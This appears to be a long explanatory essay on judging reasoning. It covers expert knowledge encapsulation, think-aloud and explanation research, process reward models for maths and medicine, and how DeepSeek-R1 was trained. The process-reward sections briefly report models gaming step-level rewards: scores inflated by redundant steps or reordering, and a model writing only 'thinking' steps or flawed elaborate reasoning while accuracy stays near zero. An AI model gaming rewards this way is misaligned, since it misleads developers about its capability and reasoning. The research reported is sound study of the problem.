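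Schmidt and Boshuizen explain this by what they call knowledge encapsulation. Students first learn medicine as long chains of cause and effect. If someone who injects drugs arrives with a fever and shaking chills, a student might reason that a dirty needle carried bacteria into the blood, that the immune system reacted by releasing certain substances, and that these made the brain raise the body's temperature. An experienced doctor might just write "sepsis". After using the chain with many patients, the doctor no longer goes through each step and uses a single clinical concept instead. People at an intermediate stage have learned the long chains but don't yet condense them this way, so they have the most to write down.

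Rikers, Schmidt and Boshuizen (2000), in *Knowledge encapsulation and the intermediate effect*, found that the proportion of such summarising concepts rose with expertise, both in what people recalled and in their explanations of the disease, as this theory predicts.

Experts can supply the detail they leave out, as we would expect if it is only packed away. In *On the Role of Biomedical Knowledge in Clinical Reasoning*, Boshuizen and Schmidt (1992) had people think aloud about a case and then explain it afterwards. Together, the two tasks showed that experts had deeper biomedical knowledge than novices or intermediates. This rules out the explanation that experts give short accounts because they have forgotten their basic science. In *Inducing Expertise Shifts in Clinical Case* (2005), Wimmers, Schmidt and colleagues gave some participants instructions that led them to analyse the case in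 more detail. The instructions changed what the experts recalled but had no effect on the novices or intermediates, who presumably had no more detail to add.

The intermediate effect is less secure than the theory. It disappeared in Schmidt and Boshuizen's first experiment when they limited the time for studying the case. In their second experiment, they produced it by priming people's knowledge of how the disease works. Eberhard, Klomp and colleagues (2009) found it in dentistry, where fifth-year students recalled more than younger students or experts, although diagnoses grew more accurate with experience. But *A failure to reproduce the intermediate effect in clinical case recall* (1998) describes a close repeat of the 1993 study with four cases, in which the effect didn't appear, although internists again diagnosed more accurately than students. Wimmers and colleagues suspect that differences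 in recall show up only when something disrupts the way people normally process a case. Recall studies also bear only indirectly on how an evaluator would judge an explanation, because people can remember more of a case without explaining it better.

Doctors seem to spell out their reasoning more easily than surgeons do, perhaps because doctors learned the causal chains in words before compressing them. Much of what a surgeon knows about how hard to push may never have been in words. People who learned a procedure recently might therefore be more useful to beginners than masters are. *Lessons from a pilot project in cognitive task analysis* (Walker and von Bergmann, 2015) suggests that trained students could help teach novices in dentistry because expert teachers have blind spots.

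An evaluator can learn little about how much someone knows from the length of their explanation. A doctor who could lay out the whole chain of reasoning might say only "sepsis", and so might someone who has memorised the word. Asking them to explain the steps would show which is which, at least in a field where the evaluator can follow the answer.

### When to trust judgement that comes without reasons

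Sometimes experts can't explain the steps behind a judgement, even when asked. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein spent much of his studying firefighters and others whose intuitions worked remarkably well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to determine when each of them was right and found that they largely agreed.

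Kahneman and Klein propose two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough that the cues a person notices reliably predict outcomes, and the person must have had a chance to learn those regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Fire commanders and chess players meet both conditions fairly well. People who pick individual stocks or make long-term political forecasts don't, however experienced they are. A regular environment can still involve a lot of chance, and poker players can learn good judgement in one. Kahneman and Klein also warn that confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel just as sure of an intuition in a field where there was nothing to learn.

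Some nurses in intensive care for newborns could tell that a premature baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Interviewers used cognitive task analysis to identify the cues the nurses were using. Some of these weren't yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. An evaluator who graded the nurses' reasoning against a textbook would have marked some of their best evidence as wrong.

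The blood tests gave people a reason to believe the nurses. An evaluator who can't check the outcome of a case can still look at how the same person did on similar cases whose outcomes are known. That record is usually better evidence than a well-written explanation. It has to cover the same kind of task, though. Kahneman and Klein point out that professionals are often skilled at some parts of their job and poor at others, and may not know which are which.

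The same conditions apply to evaluators. Someone who grades reasoning for years without learning which answers were right has had no chance to find out which features of reasoning go with correct answers. They may strongly and consistently prefer full steps or brevity, but they formed that intuition without feedback. A model trained on their preferences would learn them whether or not they had any basis.

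An AI model trained with an outcome reward on maths problems gets huge amounts of clear feedback in a very regular environment, so its terse answer to a similar problem deserves some trust. It has had no such training on tasks where nobody can check the answers, so an answer without reasons deserves much less trust there. These are also the tasks where evaluators have the least feedback on their own preferences. They would do better to ask for reasons where a different choice would change the answer, as Yudkowsky and colleagues' clinicians did with their shorter checklists, than to reward every step that a thorough beginner would write down.

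## What happens when people must explain while solving a problem

Asking people to explain their reasoning can change it. A doctor who has to justify every question to an examiner may start choosing questions that are easy to justify. Psychologists who study problem solving have long worried about this, because much of their evidence comes from people who talk while they work. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that talking does little harm if people only say what they are already thinking, but that having to explain can change how they solve the problem.

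### Saying thoughts and justifying them

Suppose someone multiplies 45 by 17 in their head. If they think aloud, they might say "seven fives, 35, carry three, 315, then 450, so 765". If they have to explain each step, they might say "I'm splitting 17 into 10 and 7, because multiplying by 10 is easy". They may never have put that reason into words, and while looking for the words they could notice that 20 × 45 − 3 × 45 is quicker and switch to that method.

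To get people to think aloud, experimenters tell them to say whatever crosses their mind without planning it. To get explanations, they might tell people to give a reason for each move in a puzzle.

Ericsson and Simon base their predictions on short-term memory, which holds the few things a person is attending to at any moment. People can report what is in it, but not steps that never enter it. An adult who adds 3 and 4 gets 7 with no intermediate steps to report. As people practise a skill, more of its steps bypass short-term memory, so people can't report them.

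If a thought is already in words, saying it aloud should change nothing. If it is an image, the person has to find words for it, which may take time but shouldn't change the solution. But people often don't attend to their reasons while they work, so when asked to explain, they have to produce one, and doing so can affect what they try next.

The experiments that Ericsson and Simon review mostly fit the prediction about thinking aloud. In one by Karpf, 60 people looked at pairs of letters that differed in size, colour and other features, and had to work out which feature mattered. Those who thought aloud solved as many problems as those who stayed silent, but took about 50% longer. In another comparison, seven people who thought aloud while looking for logic proofs explored much the same routes, including dead ends, as 64 people who worked silently.

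### Explaining often helps

In the Tower of Hanoi, people move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In 1962, Gagné and Smith had some people give a reason for each move while they practised with two to five disks. These people found shorter solutions during practice. On a later six-disk puzzle, they also needed fewer moves and less time than people who had practised without giving reasons.

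A follow-up by Wilder and Harvey suggests that finding the reasons mattered more than saying them aloud. People who stated their reasons silently did as well as those who spoke, and both groups needed fewer moves than people who weren't told to state reasons. All three groups took about the same time, so extra practice time doesn't explain the gain.

A 2011 meta-analysis by Mark Fox, Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best, *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, compares people who talked while they worked with people who worked silently, across 94 studies and nearly 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance (r = −0.03), even after accounting for whether the task was mainly visual, but instructions to describe or explain improved it. Both tended to make people slower.

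So on average, having to explain made people better at these tasks. This is strong evidence against the simple idea that demanding explanations reduces capability, but weaker evidence that explaining helps skilled people. Someone new to the Tower of Hanoi may move disks without much planning, and having to give reasons makes them plan. An expert who already plans well has less to gain.

Explaining also seems to have no effect on some tasks. Berndt Brehmer had people predict a number from the length of a line and, after each prediction, describe their rule clearly enough for someone else to use it. Describing the rule had no detectable effect. Ericsson and Simon suggest that people were probably already thinking of the necessary numbers, so the instruction didn't require them to think of anything new.

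Only one of the experiments in their review clearly involved highly skilled people. Baranowski asked psychologists to make two series of clinical judgements. In the second series, some of them had to talk through their judgements, and the experimenter asked questions whenever a case seemed to need more explanation. These psychologists took two or three times as long as those who worked silently. The formula that best described their first judgements predicted their second ones less well than it did for the silent group, which suggests that explaining had changed how much weight they gave to different signs. These measures don't show whether the judgements got better or worse. But an evaluator who asked these psychologists to explain would probably have learned about a way of judging somewhat different from their usual one.

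### Insight problems

The best-known evidence that talking while solving a problem can hurt performance comes from what psychologists call insight problems. These are puzzles where the obvious approach fails and people get stuck until another one occurs to them, often suddenly. In one example, someone offers a dealer an antique bronze coin stamped "544 B.C.", and the dealer calls the police. The coin must be fake because nobody in 544 B.C. could have dated it by the birth of Christ.

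In *Thoughts Beyond Words* (1993), Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks gave undergraduates six insight problems, with six minutes for each. After two minutes, they interrupted the students for a minute and a half. Some had to write down how they had been trying to solve the problem, and others did a crossword. A second experiment added a group that worked without a break. The table shows the share of problems each group solved.

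| Experiment | Wrote down their approach | Did a crossword | Worked without a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (86 students) | 35.6% | 45.8% | not tested |
| Second (123 students) | 37.3% | 47.5% | 51.2% |

The students who wrote did worse even though they had an extra minute and a half to think about each problem. In the second experiment, those who did the crossword did no better than those who kept working, so the benefits of a rest don't explain the gap.

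Part of the gap appeared before anyone had written anything. In the first two minutes of the first experiment, the students who were going to write solved 15.3% of the problems and the others solved 21.7%. This difference wasn't statistically significant on its own, but Schooler and colleagues suggest that students may have worked differently because they knew they would have to describe their strategies. If so, expecting an evaluator could be enough to change how someone thinks.

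Writing about one's strategy isn't thinking aloud in Ericsson and Simon's sense, so these results don't contradict them. But the next two experiments do, because they had some students say whatever crossed their mind while others worked in silence. Both groups tried to solve three insight problems and three logic puzzles of similar difficulty, such as finding the culprit among four suspects when only one of their statements is true. In both experiments, thinking aloud made students less successful at the insight problems but not at the logic puzzles. In the last experiment, the two groups' success rates differed by 35 percentage points on the insight problems and by less than 2 on the logic puzzles.

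Students who solved the insight problems aloud took no longer than those who solved them silently, and both groups usually finished well before the time limit. So the students who talked probably didn't solve fewer problems because talking slowed them down, which was the most Ericsson and Simon had expected it to do. Schooler and colleagues argue instead that talking draws attention to the thoughts that are easy to express. To solve the coin problem, a student has to remember what "B.C." stands for and see why it matters. People can't describe a search through memory while it is going on, so if they keep talking about the approach they have already thought of, they may be less likely to find another.

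Some students in the last experiment also got a hint that they might be stuck on the wrong approach and should try a different one. Those who thought aloud were still 22 points behind on insight problems, but now also 29 points behind on logic puzzles. Schooler and colleagues suspect that the hint made students search their memories for a trick in puzzles that didn't have one. On this view, whether talking does harm depends on how someone tries to solve a problem, and the type of problem only roughly predicts it.

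The 35-point gap is probably larger than the typical effect on insight problems. Schooler and colleagues chose the three problems for the later experiments because these had shown the biggest effects in the earlier ones. They also reminded students who fell silent for 15 seconds to keep talking. People often go quiet just before an insight, so some of the reminders may have interrupted students who were about to have one.

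Later attempts to find the effect have had mixed results. Other researchers looked for it in three insight puzzles and found no sign of it. In two further studies with 201 people, thinking aloud did not affect performance on verbal trick questions. Another experiment used both insight and ordinary problems, some verbal and some spatial. Thinking aloud hurt performance more on spatial problems than on verbal ones, but no more on insight problems than on ordinary ones.

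That last result suggests that the trouble may come from turning pictures into words. But Schooler and colleagues found that talking hurt performance on problems that involve no picture, such as the coin problem, about as much as on visual ones. This is some evidence against that explanation, though they had very few problems to compare.

Schooler had already found a similar effect in which describing a face made people worse at recognising it later. One explanation was that people remembered their inaccurate description instead of the face. *Verbalization produces a transfer inappropriate processing shift* (2002) points out two problems with this. Several studies found no link between the quality of people's descriptions and how well they recognised the faces, and the harm often extended to things they hadn't described. Both findings fit better with the idea that talking temporarily changes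 how people think. *Skimming the Surface* (Lane and Schooler, 2004) adds that talking can also impair work with purely verbal material if the mental process is hard to describe.

These replies explain why the effect might appear in some studies and not others, but they also make the theory harder to test. Testing it requires predicting which tasks depend on thoughts that people can't report, and Schooler and colleagues acknowledged that they had no good theory of that. They advised including a group that works silently. The evidence suggests that thinking aloud is usually harmless and sometimes hurts performance, but it doesn't show that insight problems in general are the exception.

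### Giving reasons that weren't the cause

Even if explaining doesn't affect how well someone performs, the explanation can be wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) collected cases in which people confidently gave reasons for their behaviour that had little to do with what caused it.

In one experiment, researchers set up what looked like a consumer survey in a shop and asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the interviewers asked why, nobody mentioned the pair's position. The interviewers then asked directly whether position could have mattered, and nearly everyone said no.

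Nisbett and Wilson think that people in this situation look for a sensible reason for choosing stockings instead of recalling how they made the choice. Another of their experiments tests this idea more directly. They gave 152 students an upsetting scene from a novel, with or without certain descriptive passages. The passages made no difference to how moved the students said they were, but most of those who had read them believed the passages had made the scene more powerful. Students who had read the scene without the passages predicted almost exactly the same effect, so the first group's reports seem to contain nothing that an outsider couldn't have guessed.

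Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position because they didn't want to look foolish. They also say their studies don't show that people could never report such processes accurately.

Ericsson and Simon reply that many of the questions in this research were about things people never had in memory. A shopper may remember noticing the texture of a pair of stockings, but has no memory of what they would have chosen had the pairs been in a different order. The researchers could see the effect of position only by comparing many people's choices. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related argument that critics confuse the process of deciding with its causes, and that people can observe only the process.

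This is a good defence of people's ability to report their thoughts, but it is less helpful to someone who reads an explanation to find out what influenced a decision, because the shoppers were wrong about what influenced theirs.

Both sides also discuss a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, in which people had to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling too far apart to reach at once. One solution is to attach a weight to a cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third later said the moving cord had helped, even after persistent questioning. Maier had first shown some people a useless hint by twirling a weight on a cord, and all of them credited that instead. Nisbett and Wilson think this casts doubt even on the people who gave the right explanation. Ericsson and Simon point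 out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step did mention the hint. The people who didn't mention it said the idea had come all at once, so they may have had no intermediate thoughts to remember.

Ericsson and Simon most trust reports that people give during a task or immediately afterwards, about particular thoughts and without leading questions. If an experimenter asks "did you use this subgoal?" and the person says yes, they may only be agreeing. If they mention the subgoal unprompted while working, it is much harder to explain how they could have done so without using it. Such reports can match behaviour closely. Dulany and O'Connell had people state a rule for sorting cards as they went along, and they put the card where they had said they would in all but 11 of 34,408 trials. But even a report this accurate can be incomplete, so someone's failure to mention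 an influence is only weak evidence that it played no part.

### Reporting and justifying in models

The finding that thinking aloud is mostly harmless doesn't carry over directly to AI models. People can think for as long as they like without speaking, but a model may need its chain of thought as working memory, so even an instruction to write down its working can greatly change what it can do.

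The further instruction to justify each step to a reader might make a model plan better, as it did for people learning the Tower of Hanoi. It might also keep the model on an approach that is easy to defend, or lead it to give sensible reasons that had no effect on its answer, like the shoppers' reasons for choosing stockings. The effect probably depends on the task, so developers would need to try both instructions on the same problems and compare the answers as well as the explanations.

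## Human labels on each step of a maths solution

Maths is a good place to test process supervision, in which people judge each step of a model's solution and developers train on those judgements. Each problem has a known answer, so researchers can evaluate answers as well as explanations. Process supervision is the most direct way to reward steps that people approve of, and it has produced the strongest evidence that rewarding such steps can make models more capable.

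It usually works like this:

1. A model writes many solutions, each split into steps.
2. People label the steps, for instance as correct or incorrect.
3. Developers train another model, called a process reward model, to predict the labels.
4. The process reward model scores the steps of new solutions.

Developers can use the scores to pick the best of several solutions or as a reward in reinforcement learning. Only reinforcement learning changes the model that wrote the solutions.

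### Similar answers, better reasoning

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school word problems. They measured how often the model's final answer was wrong (final-answer error) and how often a solution with the right answer contained at least one wrong step (reasoning error). In one such solution, a model wrote that someone "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are "2 days in a day", but still correctly concluded that the person uses 12 masks in two days.

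Labellers saw the problem and a reference solution, and marked the first major mistake in the model's solution. A step counted as a major mistake if it contained an incorrect statement or if the model would have to undo it to reach the right answer. After cleaning, the dataset had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

The table shows some of the results. In each case, the model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and Uesato and colleagues chose one by majority vote or with a reward model. An outcome reward model learns only from whether solutions ended in the right answer.

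| How the model learned | How they chose a solution | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
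| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on process scores | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on outcome scores | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |

Uesato and colleagues treat imitating full human solutions as a kind of process feedback. Imitation led to about the same final-answer error as rewarding right answers, but much less reasoning error. Labelling each step added little further improvement. The reasoning error of 3.5% could be from 0.5% to 6.5%, depending on whether both raters or only one had to call a step wrong, so the differences between process and outcome reward models are well within the noise.

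Outcome reward models did so well partly because they had learned to judge steps. Their predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels used to train them only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognise a correct step more easily than it can work out the answer internally. They warn that this may not carry over to other subjects, because wrong steps in maths rarely lead to right answers.

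### Better answers on harder problems

Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-4, with harder problems and far more labels. People labelled each step as positive, negative or neutral, where neutral covered steps that were subtly misleading, or valid but a poor idea. The dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To get more out of each label, the researchers tried to show people solutions that the current reward model scored highly but that reached a wrong answer, since the reward model must have missed a mistake in each.

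For the main test, GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. The process reward model's choice was correct for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for majority voting. It also did best on more than 200 questions from recent physics, chemistry, calculus and competition maths exams, with 72.9% correct, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

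The two reward models had trained on different solutions, so this comparison isn't quite fair. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, which the large process reward model labelled in place of humans. Process supervision still did clearly better, including against an outcome reward model trained on the large model's labels for whole solutions. So the advantage probably comes from labels that show where a solution goes wrong.

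OpenAI, in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), said that the method had a "negative alignment tax, at least in the math domain", meaning that a safer method had improved performance. This claim goes a bit further than the experiment. Lightman and colleagues deliberately didn't use reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions, so they showed that step labels are a good guide to which solution is right, but not that a model reasons better after training to earn approval. The closest evidence for such an improvement comes from Uesato and colleagues, who reduced final-answer error from 14.1% to 12.9% using reinforcement learning on process scores.

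The experiment also didn't compare terse solutions with detailed ones. Lightman and colleagues had first fine-tuned GPT-4 to write one step per line, so the solutions the reward models ranked had much the same format.

### What a labeller does with a correct leap

The expert's line from the opening example, 10² − 2 × 21, is fine under Uesato and colleagues' definition because it is true and leads to the answer. The PRM800K rules are stricter about steps that are hard to verify. Under its instructions, checking a step should take about 30 seconds, or longer if the labeller was rusty in that area of maths. Labellers could use a calculator or quickly look up a theorem, but if they felt they needed pen and paper, they were to mark the step as bad because the model hadn't explained it well enough. The label for 10² − 2 × 21 therefore depends on whether the labeller knows the identity behind it.

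The rule is sensible. Suppose the model had left out the factor of 2 and written 10² − 21 = 79. To a labeller who doesn't know the identity, this looks much like the correct line. Rejecting both is safer than approving both, but it trains the reward model to give correct leaps low scores. A PRM800K rating is −1, 0 or +1, so the rating alone doesn't show whether the labeller thought a step was wrong or just hard to check.

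Under the instructions, the ideal step made progress and was still quick for a labeller to check, so small steps weren't always favoured. Labellers were to mark a step as neutral if it only restated an earlier one. A model looking for the last digit of 2^10000 could list the first few powers of 2 and get full marks, but not if it went on listing them long after the pattern was clear. A sensible attempt that turned out to be a dead end could also get the top rating.

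*VersaPRM* (2025), which uses synthetic data to extend process reward models to several subjects, has a nearly identical rule, under which a step is bad if it takes extensive effort to verify, even if it is correct.

Automatic labelling can avoid this preference. One common method has a model continue from a given step many times and labels the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. The step 10² − 2 × 21 would score very well, because only arithmetic remains. But a false step could also score well if the model often corrects the mistake. The method measures whether a step helps the model reach the right answer, rather than whether the step is valid or whether a person likes it.

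### How step size affects the score

To compare whole solutions, developers have to combine the step scores into one number, and the method they use can favour long or short solutions. Suppose one solution has six small steps, each scored 0.98, and another has two large steps, each scored 0.95. The last column shows the short solution with two extra steps, each scored 0.99, that only restate earlier steps.

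| Way of combining scores | Six small steps | Two large steps | Two large steps and two restatements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.886 | 0.903 | 0.885 |
| Minimum | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Sum | 5.88 | 1.90 | 3.88 |

Taking the product of the step scores favours the compressed solution, while taking the minimum favours the detailed one. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct, so the compressed solution should rank higher. Lightman and colleagues used the product.

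The minimum depends only on the weakest step, so a model can raise it by cutting steps into smaller pieces. Splitting each large step of the short solution into three equally reliable parts would give each part a score of about 0.983. The product would stay at 0.903 because the reasoning is no more reliable, but the minimum would rise from 0.95 to 0.983.

The compressed solution's product is only slightly higher, though. If labellers' dislike of leaps lowered the score of each large step from 0.95 to 0.94, the product would fall to 0.884, below that of the detailed solution. So a small preference for easily checked steps can change which solution a developer picks, even when the developer combines the scores sensibly.

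Adding up the step scores is riskier, because each extra step with a positive score increases the total reward. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning run in which a model rewarded this way learned to write only thinking steps, which scored highly, and never solved the problem. The proposed fix is to base the reward on the lowest-scoring step, which removes the incentive to add steps.

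### Valid steps and steps that look valid

A reward model trained on approval might learn what makes a step valid, or just what approved steps tend to look like. One test is to change how a solution reads without changing whether it is right. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *EST-PRM*, using 4,687 solutions and five reward models. They added redundant steps, reordered independent steps, or inserted phrases such as "clearly".

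The reward models had different weaknesses. Adding redundant steps raised Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's score by more than 10% for 47.6% of the solutions. Math-Shepherd was most sensitive to the order of the steps. The correlation between its scores and correctness was 0.38 on the original solutions and fell by 0.15 after the steps were reordered. Three annotators checked a sample and found that the reasoning remained valid in 96% of the solutions with added steps but only 89% of the reordered ones. Shihab and colleagues removed invalid cases before calculating the results.

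*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to conflict with this one, but the two can be reconciled. When Tiwari and colleagues rephrased solutions or changed how wordy they were, the scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and another reward model, Skywork, nearly always changed by less than 0.1. A rise from 0.50 to 0.56 is more than 10% but less than 0.1. They also took the lowest step score as Qwen's score for a solution, so adding a step can't raise that score unless it changes the scores of other steps.

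A reward model that ignores style may still fail to check validity. When Tiwari and colleagues paired solutions with unrelated questions, Qwen's scores mostly stayed high. Skywork gave the mismatched pairs lower scores but was worse at penalising false assumptions inserted into the reasoning.

These weaknesses matter more in reinforcement learning, because the model can find them by trial and error. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small model on competition problems, using only process scores as the reward. The scores rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. A model that small would probably have struggled with these problems anyway, so the stronger evidence is that accuracy hardly changed as the reward rose. With Skywork as the judge, the model learned to write elaborate but flawed reasoning. With Qwen, it learned to write very little, which helps avoid errors when the score depends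 on the worst step.

A developer can limit the damage by tying process rewards to the outcome. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method for code, Posterior GRPO, that rewards good reasoning only if the final program is correct. The judge's preferences can still affect which correct programs earn more reward.

### Process reward models in 2025 and 2026

Specialised process reward models have improved a lot, but they aren't obviously the best judges of reasoning. ProcessBench tests whether a judge can find the first error in a maths solution, or recognise that there isn't one. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, report these scores out of 100:

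| Judge | Score |
|---|---|
| o1-mini, a general reasoning model given a prompt | 87.9 |
| GPRM, with 14 billion parameters | 75.8 |
| GPT-4o, given a prompt | 61.9 |
| A 7-billion-parameter model trained on PRM800K | 56.5 |
| Math-Shepherd, with 7 billion parameters | 31.5 |

OpenAI released o1-mini in 2024, so current reasoning models would presumably do even better. Specialised reward models are probably useful mainly because they are small and take little compute to run on millions of steps. Newer reward models also do better on hard problems. The model trained on PRM800K scored 68.2 on grade-school problems and 44.3 on the hardest set, while GPRM scored about 75 on both.

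Zhang and colleagues argue that most process reward models make mistakes because they judge each step without the steps that follow. Reasoning models often explore an idea, find a problem and turn back. A reward model that reads only up to the current step may treat this detour as the first error. In their tests, the judge put the first error in the wrong place in 37.6% of cases without the later steps and 15.7% with them. The PRM800K labellers had instructions to accept sensible dead ends, but a reward model without the later steps may have difficulty telling a sensible dead end from a mistake.

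Good labels are still scarce. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, call them "a central bottleneck" and derive theirs from a model's internal workings. Some language models are mixtures of experts, which send each token to a few of many smaller networks. Deng and colleagues found that steps tended to be better when the model chose these networks more decisively and more consistently. They trained a reward model to predict a score based on this pattern, without anyone labelling steps. Across 30 combinations of model and task, it did at least as well as two other automatically trained reward models. The average gain was only about 1.5 points, though, and they didn't compare it with human labels.

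*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that other researchers use formal verification tools to label steps. Methods like these would make process supervision depend less on human approval. If a formal tool can prove the result, it can accept a leap that no labeller could check in 30 seconds.

Process rewards don't always help. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports rewarding steps by using a language model as judge, by matching intermediate values, and by other rules. None worked for any of three model sizes on two datasets, and even the plausible rewards were specific to one kind of task. DeepSeek also decided against learned process rewards for R1.

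### Step labels in medicine and biology

Correct steps are harder to define outside maths. *BioPRM* (2026) describes a model that judges each step of a biological protocol, names the type of error, and separately judges the whole protocol. In medicine, Med-PRM gives a judge relevant documents to consult while it assesses each step. Its developers reported over 80% accuracy on medical exam questions with 8-billion-parameter models, according to *MedPRMBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can find errors in medical reasoning.

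*FaithMed* (2026) comes closest to the checklists that examiners use for doctors. Its rubric covers asking a question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it and assessing the result. For example, a search step gets credit for how well it acquires evidence, and a step after a successful search for how well it appraises and applies the results. Scoring steps this way is better than rewarding every possible sign of thoroughness, but it still assumes that good medical reasoning visibly follows these stages, and experienced doctors may skip some of them.

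Experts have also guided the design of step labels for notes that models write about patients' visits. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) describes a reward model that scores each step of a note and how completely the note covers each medical problem. In one example, it gave a low completeness score to a plan that left out an MRI scan, an omission that scores for the individual written steps would miss. The aim was to select the note that was most accurate and that physicians preferred, but these can be different notes. A physician in a hurry might prefer a short note that leaves out a detail the next doctor needs, and a reward model trained on that choice would learn to score such notes highly.

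## DeepSeek-R1: rewriting a model's reasoning in a human style

In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released two reasoning models built from the same starting model. For the first, R1-Zero, it rewarded correct answers and let the model reason in any style. R1-Zero became very good at maths, but its reasoning was hard to read. For the second, R1, DeepSeek had the reasoning rewritten in a conversational style, trained a model on the result, and rewarded it for sticking to one language. The full version of *DeepSeek-R1*, with its appendices, gives test scores for every stage, which provides a rare chance to check whether making a large model's reasoning pleasant to read worsens its performance.

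### Training without human solutions

The starting model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters and had only learned to predict text. To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek gave it questions in maths, coding, science and logic, and told it to put its reasoning and its answer in separate, labelled parts. The model wrote 16 responses to each question. A response earned an accuracy reward if its answer was right, and a format reward of equal weight for labelling the parts correctly. The algorithm then compared the 16 responses with each other:

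advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Training made responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less so.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high school maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. This training included no examples of how to check its work.

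DeepSeek acknowledges that V3-Base's training data included many examples of reasoning from the web, including pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek therefore repeated the training on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released before OpenAI's first reasoning model and so not trained on any such model's outputs. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the conventionally fine-tuned version of Qwen2-Math-7B.

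### Do human examples cap performance?

DeepSeek skipped the usual fine-tuning on example solutions because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored. *DeepSeek-R1* makes the stronger claim that human examples cap the performance of a model trained to copy them, partly because human-written solutions often omit reflection and verification. A textbook solution, for example, doesn't show the author's false starts or their check for a sign error. A model that imitates such solutions learns to write as though the first attempt always works. Reinforcement learning might never restore the checking, since an all-or-nothing reward can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally.

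This is plausible, but it mostly concerns how people write up solutions. People who think aloud while working on logic proofs follow approaches that fail, and the geometry experts' finished proofs were reconstructions that left out their planning. In some ways, R1-Zero's long, hesitant reasoning resembles a recording of someone at work more than a textbook solution does.

The claim that human examples cap a model's reasoning goes further than the evidence. R1-Zero scored 77.9% on AIME, against 39.2% for DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek made from the same base model by more conventional training. But V3 hadn't had R1-Zero's long reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, so we can't tell how much V3's fine-tuning examples held it back. A proper test would be to fine-tune one copy of the base model on human solutions, leave another copy alone, and then give both the same reinforcement learning.

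R1 is some evidence against a strict cap, because it started from examples in a human style and still scored slightly higher than R1-Zero on AIME. However, those examples were R1-Zero's own reasoning, rewritten with the checking left in. I think that imitating human solutions is a poor way to get the best reasoning if training stops there, and that the effect on a model that goes on to reinforcement learning is still unknown.

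### How DeepSeek rewrote the reasoning

R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought, and its final summary gave only the answer. DeepSeek produced more readable examples in five steps:

1. R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each of thousands of problems.
2. DeepSeek kept solutions that had the right answer and a readable format, using rules to detect repetition and mixed languages.
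3. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style.
4. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote more of it, with the annotators' versions as examples. It also translated the reasoning into the language of the question and added a short, clear solution at the end.
5. People checked the results.

DeepSeek preferred first-person reasoning that began with understanding the problem and then went into detail, with reflection and verification. This style already included the habits that R1-Zero had developed, so the rewriting probably changed the wording more than the strategy. That may be why R1 could recover most of R1-Zero's ability in maths.

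DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on these examples to make Dev1, a first version of R1. It then trained Dev1 using reinforcement learning with a reward for consistent language, which produced Dev2. DeepSeek used Dev2 to generate about 600,000 correct solutions, leaving out any whose reasoning mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the combined set to make Dev3. A second round of reinforcement learning produced R1.

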